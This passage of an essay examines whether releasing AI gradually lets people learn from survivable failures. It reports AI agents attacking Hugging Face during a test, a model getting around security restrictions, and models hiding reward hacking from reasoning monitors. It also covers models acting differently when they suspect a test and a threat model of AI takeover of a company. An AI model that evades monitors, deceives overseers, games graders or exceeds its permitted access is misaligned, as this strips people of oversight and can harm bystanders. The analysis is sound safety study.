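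The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* and points out that some critical tries carry little risk. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison they would never learn from the mistake. But the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. So a critical try is a serious problem only if failure is reasonably likely and practice can't make it unlikely.

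Carlsmith says the first critical try comes when AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries to. He chooses this point because people's safety then depends on what AI systems choose to do, and no longer on limits to their abilities. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Who could take control | What might prevent it |
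|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Defences strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs that plan together | Stopping AIs from coordinating, and relying less on AIs to guard other AIs |
| Several AIs that seek power separately within a short time | Little that people can do easily, since the AIs don't need to communicate |
| Several AIs that seek power separately over a long time | Noticing and correcting each attempt before the next |

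Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid a situation where one AI acts alone, and should try to. A situation where several AIs plan together is harder to avoid. To restrain one very powerful AI, people may need other powerful AIs to monitor it and defend against it, and all of these AIs might then be strong enough to take over if they cooperated. Tools that don't act on their own could do some of the guarding, but he is not confident that they would be enough.

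Whether people can recover after an AI copies its own weights can depend on whether, and how soon, other AI systems do the same. In Carlsmith's example, an AI escapes from a laboratory and spreads across server farms in one country, and later another AI, unaware of the first, does the same elsewhere. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months later, but they may not have time if it comes a few days later.

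Developers may not know when they are making the critical try. Success wouldn't end the danger, because the next system might be more powerful and need its own critical try.

### What people can learn beforehand

The claim that one try must succeed is different from the claim that people can learn nothing before it. The astronauts had to land safely on the moon the first time, but engineers had already learned a great deal from earlier flights. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a forum post, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and from trial and error.

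Yudkowsky and Soares also make a more careful claim in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that researchers can study weaker systems and even simulate an opportunity for them to take over, but argue that applying those lessons to a superintelligence requires an untested theory about how AI minds change as they grow more capable. They compare such a test to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. He knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

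Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered them in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in the discussion below it. He said that in reality there would be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last. They would start with an intern's work, later manage teams, and then run a town and after that a province. Barak finds it very unlikely that all of them would look perfectly helpful until one could rule the world, because they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

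He expects to see failures "growing in magnitude" long before one that could kill everyone. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will have had many chances to succeed and missed them all. He still thinks humanity could fail, since people might explain the failures away, and he agrees that present alignment methods won't be enough for much stronger systems. His argument depends on dangerous systems being scaled-up versions of today's.

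One commenter compared the move to more powerful AI with taking a machine built in America to Australia, where it usually still works. The comparison is a fair reminder that new conditions don't always cause failure, but it leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that the ability to take over might give an AI a new reason to misbehave.

Another commenter described how an AI could grow steadily more dangerous without any visible failures. Suppose its chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days. If the company could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18 instead, giving the company an opportunity to catch it. But the attempt would still have an 18% chance of success, which is a terrible risk to take for one experiment.

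Barak replied that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. He argued that with many copies of a model in use, and several companies releasing their own models, some would probably act too early and get caught. This reply is good if the systems have different goals, but weaker if they share the same goals and are willing to let a later system take over. Another commenter pointed out that researchers might then catch only the systems that are bad at hiding, which may differ in important ways from those that are good at it.

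A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of AI, accepted that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would be too fast for Barak's argument to work. Unlike Barak, he didn't expect failures such as an AI taking over its company's data centre and getting caught before it could do worse. He agreed with Barak that such failures would help if they happened repeatedly, because people would have several opportunities to learn how to control systems that powerful.

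The most direct objection came from a commenter who took Barak to be arguing that, by the time a failure could be fatal, people will have recovered from so many failures in similar systems that they can be nearly certain a fatal one won't happen. The commenter thought current methods are better described as "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size", meaning that better training may make failures steadily rarer without limiting how bad the remaining ones can be. Barak said he wasn't sure he understood the objection, and repeated that he expected harm to grow roughly exponentially over time before any extinction. Such growth would give people warning, but it doesn't show that recovering from small failures makes a large one less likely.

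### What a record of survival is worth

AI developers now have a substantial record of failures that everyone survived. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in which its systems had acted against its intentions (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A hypothetical example with numbers can show how reassuring such a record should be.

If each new release has a 1% chance of causing a failure that nobody can recover from, the chance of getting through 20 releases safely is 82% (0.99^20). If the risk is 5% per release, the chance is still 36%, so 20 safe releases are weak evidence against either figure. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 safe releases in a row, yet that risk adds up to a 39% chance of such a failure over just 50 releases. These calculations assume that every release is equally risky. If stronger systems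 are more dangerous, past releases are even weaker evidence that future ones will be safe.

Smaller failures can provide much better evidence, but only if they are related to catastrophic ones. Suppose someone thinks a developer's methods are equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the methods are sound, each release has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable failure and a 3% chance of a serious but recoverable one, such as an AI that seizes a data centre and gets caught. If they are unsound, the chances are 5% and 30%. The table shows what this person should believe after ten releases without a catastrophe.

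| What else happened in the ten releases | Probability that the methods are unsound |
|---|---|
| Only minor failures, equally common with sound and unsound methods (serious ones ignored) | 38% |
| No serious failures | 2% |
| Three serious failures, all repaired | 98% |
| No serious failures, but a dangerous AI would have waited | 38% |

Survival alone reduces the probability from 50% to 38%. The chance of surviving ten releases is 99% with sound methods and 60% with unsound ones, and 60 divided by 159 is 38%. The absence of serious failures reduces it much further because unsound methods would probably have caused some. (The chance of avoiding them for ten releases is 74% with sound methods but only 3% with unsound ones.)

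Barak and his critics mainly disagree about whether unsound methods would cause serious failures early. Barak thinks they would, so he would find a clean record very reassuring. His critics think a dangerous AI might behave well until it could win. In that case, the absence of serious failures would not be evidence of safety, and the figure would stay at 38%.

People repaired all three failures, which shows that such failures can be fixed. The failures are still bad news because they show that the methods keep producing them. The record becomes reassuring only if a repair removes the underlying cause and serious failures become rarer afterwards.

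OpenAI has some evidence of such a repair. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

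That is a large improvement on the same kind of failure. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to. A score of zero is therefore less conclusive than it would be for a model that couldn't hide anything, and whether people notice failures at all is a separate problem.

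### Where OpenAI stops relying on repair

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses irreversible harms. The second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026. It sets thresholds for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also has to be plausible, measurable, new and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm comes at once or has no feasible remedy.

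Three kinds of capability met these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls High needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI notes in a footnote that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". For these capabilities, then, OpenAI does not intend to release a system first and fix problems afterward.

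Some important dangers fall outside these rules. OpenAI lists a model's ability to copy itself, survive and resist shutdown as a subject for research, because it thinks its account of that threat is not mature enough for a threshold. The failure that might be hardest to recover from therefore has no threshold of its own, although the safeguards for other capabilities cover part of it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally that the policy applies only to threats that OpenAI has already named and can measure. The policy would not cover a danger that nobody has thought of until after it appeared.

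The threshold for self-improvement has a further problem. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level is that AI research has run at five times its 2024 pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this sign comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the company had to stop. (Seven months at that pace would be enough.) OpenAI can also act on an earlier sign, a model that is better at research than human scientists, but it would have to recognise such a model in time.

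Astra was the first test of the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and later concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. On September 3, it released Astra broadly but limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, believing that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Reaching the Critical level did not keep Astra from the public for long, but it meant that OpenAI had to be satisfied with the safeguards before release instead of learning from failures afterwards.

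Even before Astra's release, OpenAI had begun to apply this requirement earlier in development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before continuing a major stage of its training. These earlier checks matter because a model can cause harm before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so withholding the model from the public would not have prevented it.

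## Failures that teach, and warning shots

A failure that people survive makes the next system safer only if they learn from it and act on what they learn. Four things have to happen:

1. The flaw shows itself in something the system does.
2. Someone notices.
3. The developer understands the cause and fixes it.
4. People with power act, if the developer's own fix isn't enough.

A developer can often deal with a small flaw without help, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Governments and rival companies matter when the fix is expensive, when every developer's systems have the same flaw, or when the right response is to slow down.

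If each of the four has an 80% chance of happening, a failure has only a 41% chance of leading to all of them (0.8^4). Repeated failures improve the odds, and after three there is a 79% chance that people have learned from at least one and acted on it. But the 79% figure assumes the failures are independent. If the same problem prevents learning each time, such as a blind spot that all the developer's testers share, three failures may be no more useful than one.

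### Flaws that appear only in use

Testers look for problems in the situations they have thought of, and users soon go beyond those. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, which users came to know by its internal name, Sydney. In long conversations the chatbot became erratic, declaring its love for a journalist and threatening other users, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts Sydney among the failures that seem extremely obvious in hindsight. The developers evidently hadn't expected a conversation to last more than a handful of turns.

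The essay's other example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Epic's test data included those prescriptions, but a doctor who needs a prediction hasn't prescribed them yet.

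Real use exposed both flaws, which counts in favour of release. But testers could have found either if they had known where to look. Microsoft's testers, for example, could have found Sydney's flaw by talking to it for an hour or two.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes flaws that were harder to foresee and that were found without any public release. OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and had begun to use it internally on a limited basis, with monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

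In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark, and OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have stopped it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants, including Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model got around a security check while trying to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and told the user it was doing so.

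OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the overall result is not. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

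OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that developers learn from watching a system do real work. But the public had no part in it, and someone who favours holding systems back would approve of how it went. OpenAI is using the term here for a much more cautious policy than giving each new model to everyone, and the success of that policy doesn't show that such broad release is necessary.

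Public release mainly exposes a model to more conversations and a wider variety of users than testing does. Suppose a flaw appears once in every 100,000 conversations. A team that holds 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, while a product with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases on the first day, though someone still has to find them among the rest. The public also includes people whom testers can't easily imitate, such as determined criminals and users in a mental health crisis.

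### How training can hide a fault

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that a common training method makes faults harder to notice. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. They can earn the money by fixing errors or by writing software that fails without reporting it. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before, and more and more problems go undetected.

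Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. In RLHF, people judge what a model does, and the developer trains the model to do more of what they approve of. The training discourages only the faults that the judges notice, so a model that turns a visible fault into an invisible one gets a better score. Because people systematically overlook certain kinds of mistake, the training selects for those mistakes, even if the model isn't clever and has no wish to deceive.

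So a company might see a problem in advance, train away the symptoms without fixing the root cause, and no longer notice that the problem is there. Wentworth considers this one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail. He also considers the objection that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that humanity has survived because wiping it out was hard with the abilities people had in the 20th century.

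One reader's more optimistic explanation was that organisations that hide too many problems usually collapse before they do much damage to outsiders. Customers leave, voters choose another government, and the people involved join healthier organisations. Another reader doubted that this protection extends to AI, since an AI system may not consist of many individuals with their own goals.

Other faults stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for, or because the harm takes too long to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to show the damage, and in effect that is what happened. Releasing the product did eventually reveal the fault, but only after generations of children had breathed the lead. (A reader pointed out that the inventors knew lead was harmful and carried on for the profits,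 so noticing was only part of the trouble.)

A commenter with a more favourable view of RLHF objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. Methods like RLHF fix some problems and hide others, and the fixes might be enough for humanity to survive if alignment turns out to be only moderately hard. For example, a model might have 100 faults, 90 of which people can see. Training might fix 70 of the visible ones and teach the model to conceal another 10.

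| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults people can see | 90 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 10 | 20 |
| All faults | 100 | 30 |

The model has 70% fewer faults than before, but someone who counts only the visible ones will think it has 89% fewer. The number of hidden faults has doubled to 20. If these are no worse than the others, the training was a success, but if one of them could cause a catastrophe, the developer has lost its best chance of discovering it.

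Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. Companies already fix the faults that customers complain about, so if trial and error is enough, ordinary business will probably supply it. If it isn't enough, a little more will hardly ever make the difference. He put the probability that trial and error fails to align AGI close to 1. His critic thought the difficulty could easily lie in between, and that even where RLHF fails, finding the failure early might lead researchers to a better method. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and work carefully towards one that fully accepts correction. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

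Google has since measured this kind of hiding. Developers read a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

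During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a reliable guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

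This was a small run that didn't contribute to any product, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But the cause is fairly clear, because in a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model talked about shortcuts roughly as much at the end as at the beginning. The result supports Wentworth's argument that training can hide faults. It also suggests that developers can limit the damage by using a model's reasoning only as evidence and not penalising what the model writes there. Google gave the accident as an example of why it follows that rule.

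### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

This makes good results difficult to interpret. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). The companies could have noticed a fault and fixed it, which is how gradual release is supposed to work, or the models could have become better at spotting when cheating would get them into trouble. AISI and Anthropic both found that an earlier model, Mythos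 5, was the most aggressive of those they examined, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things to a lesser degree.

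Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model appears to treat the situation as unreal, rather than dismissing it as playing along with an exercise. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can hurt them as badly as one that recognises them as real.

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will eventually misbehave in front of a real user, which is one reason to favor wide use. But people then discover the fault only after it has harmed someone, and a model careful enough to wait for the right moment may not misbehave until the stakes are high.

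Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, said in a personal view that developers can currently catch most cases where an AI deliberately does something bad, sometimes because the AI admits it. He described current oversight as decent but warned that people may be "playing on easy-mode today". Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. One forum commenter expects that if alignment fails, the rate of observed misbehaviour will first fall to zero, and everyone will take that for progress.

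### Finding the cause

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are bad at learning from failures even when they notice them. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with the American space programme. In January 1967 a fire during a rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the moon succeeded.

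Yudkowsky and Soares say that, by contrast, when an AI does something unexpected, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They point out that flattery was still a problem in August 2025, months after OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update. They doubt that anyone could do better, because developers grow AI systems through training and don't design the parts. They think NASA could learn from the fire because its rocket was already close to working, and that AI developers are nowhere near that point.

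The comparison is a little too pessimistic about what developers can find out. OpenAI discovered that its long-running model forgot instructions during long sessions, and the model behaved better after OpenAI trained it to remember them. That gave OpenAI a partial explanation and a matching remedy. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) are trying to make such explanations more exact by measuring which training pressures make a bad trait more common. They say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, so this work does not yet resemble an accident investigation.

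A fix that works in every test may still leave the cause in place. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a cause that ordinary tests can't detect. During training, an automated grader scores what a model does. One model may learn to do what its developer wants, and another may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two behave identically. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated them as follows:

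1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task that forced them to choose between finishing it and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor, and compared how often each copy broke the promise.

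The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because a model that reads about the grader in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for a late version were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which means the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

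These versions had received no safety training, and the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. They matter for gradual release because developers usually correct bad behaviour by training against it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only teach such a model what graders reward in one kind of situation, without changing its goals. The developer would then see the fault disappear and record a lesson learned, but the same fault would return in situations that no grader had covered.

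### The attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, called it a major warning shot, meaning a visible, survivable failure that reveals a larger danger before it arrives.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It announced this on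 July 21 and later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's report on its long-running model, which gave a favourable account of limited, monitored use, was also dated July 20. The two cases differ because the agents in the hacking test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. But the report alone is not enough to show that OpenAI reliably notices what its unreleased models do.

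The search for causes went better. OpenAI published a 37-page report and gave about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The two groups published 91 pages of their own. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to spend on it. The outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could get their cheating past it. The press had reported an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents already had a way to produce answers. Cotra listed five things she had been very wrong about beforehand, including the scale of the incident and the agents' goals.

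This is closer to an air crash investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares thought AI companies could manage. But OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at the period from July 7 to July 13, and Forlini notes that the company didn't disclose the exact instructions it had given the agents.

The attack came from a test inside the company, so it isn't an example of learning from public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concludes that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing. The attack was the clearest warning of the year, and it supports the general case for learning from failures, but it gives no reason to think that failures occur only once the public is using a system.

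Cotra argues that it might also be the last clear warning. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent cheating on its own task. Compared with that, she felt that the July incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, in which AI systems would first take over an AI company. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Within about six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a group of copies running inside an AI company without permission and without anyone noticing.
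2. If their misbehaviour grows in scale, ambition and deceptiveness by as much again, they may try very hard to do so.
3. The group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, while the company hands more and more of its work to AI.
4. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, and the group could seize power.

The agents in July made little effort to fool human investigators because they were focused on the automated scoring. Later groups could hide their actions better, and companies could play down whatever they found. Either would deprive people of a warning as clear as this one. Cotra's six-month timeframe applies only to the first item in the list, though some readers took it as a prediction of a takeover within that time.

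She made that forecast at the end of August 2026, so it is too early to check. The argument also relies on the agents developing longer-term aims. One reader suggested a simpler explanation of what happened in July, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found it useful to hide information. If that is right, better training on impossible tasks might remove much of the problem. That is only mildly reassuring, because a system that deceives people whenever doing so is useful could still be very dangerous.

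Warnings have continued since then, with AISI reporting its own incident in August and OpenAI disclosing six more in September. Cotra's claim could still be true, because it was about clear warnings, and smaller incidents are easy to dismiss.

### Whether anyone acts

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a clear warning would help much. They recall that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in experiments, and the response has been "more or less, a collective shrug". Each case happened in the least worrying way possible, perhaps in an artificial setting or only a small fraction of the time. When an AI tries a little harder the next year, people are already used to the behavior.

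They also think that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence wouldn't leave anyone the chance to respond. People may then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad users, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that the AI was too stupid to see through the trick and that the solution is a smarter one.

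*Will there be warning shots?* uses COVID-19 as its main historical example. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether such an accident caused the pandemic, but the paper argues that even a remote chance should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. In August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become more political, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

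Some warnings did lead to rules. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged, and many people think automated trading played a part. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves praise the American aviation authority, which investigates every crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents occur less than once in 20 million flight hours.

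People who put more hope in warnings argue that governments seldom regulate a danger that exists only in theory, because the costs are certain and the benefits are hard to demonstrate. After a real failure, governments can respond to something that has already happened, as they are used to doing, rather than act on a prediction. Measures that seemed impossible, such as compulsory oversight or limits on release, can then be seriously debated. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but that it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A warning shot could give people who hold this position the evidence they need to support such action.

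UK AISI acted on the warning from its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. By October 1 it had made the changes and could resume most of its work. Developers also changed their policies after the attack on Hugging Face. But these organisations were correcting their own procedures, which is much easier than getting a government to restrict a whole industry.

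The examples differ in ways that may explain their different outcomes. When the Flash Crash happened, a regulator already had authority over the markets, and circuit breakers were a fairly cheap remedy. Aviation also has a powerful regulator, and investigators can usually establish what caused a crash. Scientists disputed the cause of COVID-19, and no authority could ban the research worldwide. The attack on Hugging Face had an undisputed culprit, which should make a response easier. But no single authority oversees all AI developers, and slowing them down would be expensive.

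Preparation matters a great deal on either view. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had the plan ready. They object to waiting for such a disaster, whereas the hopeful argument is that one may well come and people should decide in advance how to respond. The case for gradual release needs more than either view offers, because it requires governments to respond well routinely and to finish before the next system makes the lesson out of date.

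Public release does have the advantage of making failures visible. Everybody could see what Sydney did, and Microsoft couldn't have kept it quiet. When a failure happens inside a company, outsiders usually depend on the company to tell them. The world first heard about the July attack from the victim. A law requiring developers to report serious internal failures could provide much of the same openness without public release.

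## Societal adaptation through exposure

The fourth premise of the argument for gradual release is that experience with weaker AI systems will lead people outside the AI companies to prepare in time for stronger ones. OpenAI can correct its own models, but it can't replace a hospital's old computers or rewrite a school's exam rules.

### How exposure could help

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given AI capability at a given level of use. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't count, and neither does limiting who can use it. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company and the government can respond at three points:

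- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can hide its staff's contact details, and the threat of punishment may deter the criminal.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff can learn to spot false emails, and the company can let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after the criminal gets in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, a buyer can't trust what the criminal sells.

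To adapt, people have to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Public release can help with each step. Users discover what a system does, defenders can test countermeasures against real misuse instead of guessing what it will look like, and politicians find it easier to change a rule once voters have experienced the problem.

People can also prepare without exposure. Bernardi and colleagues point out that tests before release, and even reports of large training runs, can give early information about a danger. For example, two American research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding security flaws became widespread. The paper recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but that reason supports releasing slowly as much as it supports releasing at all.

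Knowing about a danger is often not enough for a society to deal with it. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. According to Bernardi and colleagues, people may fail to carry out a good response because too few of them understand it, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries don't cooperate.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. The buffer runs out because any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later another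 company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner therefore opposes trying to keep such capabilities from criminals and terrorists forever, since governments would have to monitor ever more people with ever smaller computers. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling those weapons has taken treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and the controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner would rather use the buffer to build defences, for instance by helping power companies improve their security, putting the best models into defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

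Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. An early forecast gives people more time to prepare without withholding the capability from anyone, because they can start before any model has it.

Public release can start the buffer if the company hosts the model and monitors its use, because this draws attention to what the model can do while limiting what attackers can do with it. Publishing the weights can end the buffer, since attackers get the capability on the same day as everyone else.

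Toner doesn't promise that the buffers will be long enough, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also excludes the danger of AI systems taking control. People have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument supports the fourth premise for misuse but doesn't settle whether it holds for takeover.

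### Why society might have decades

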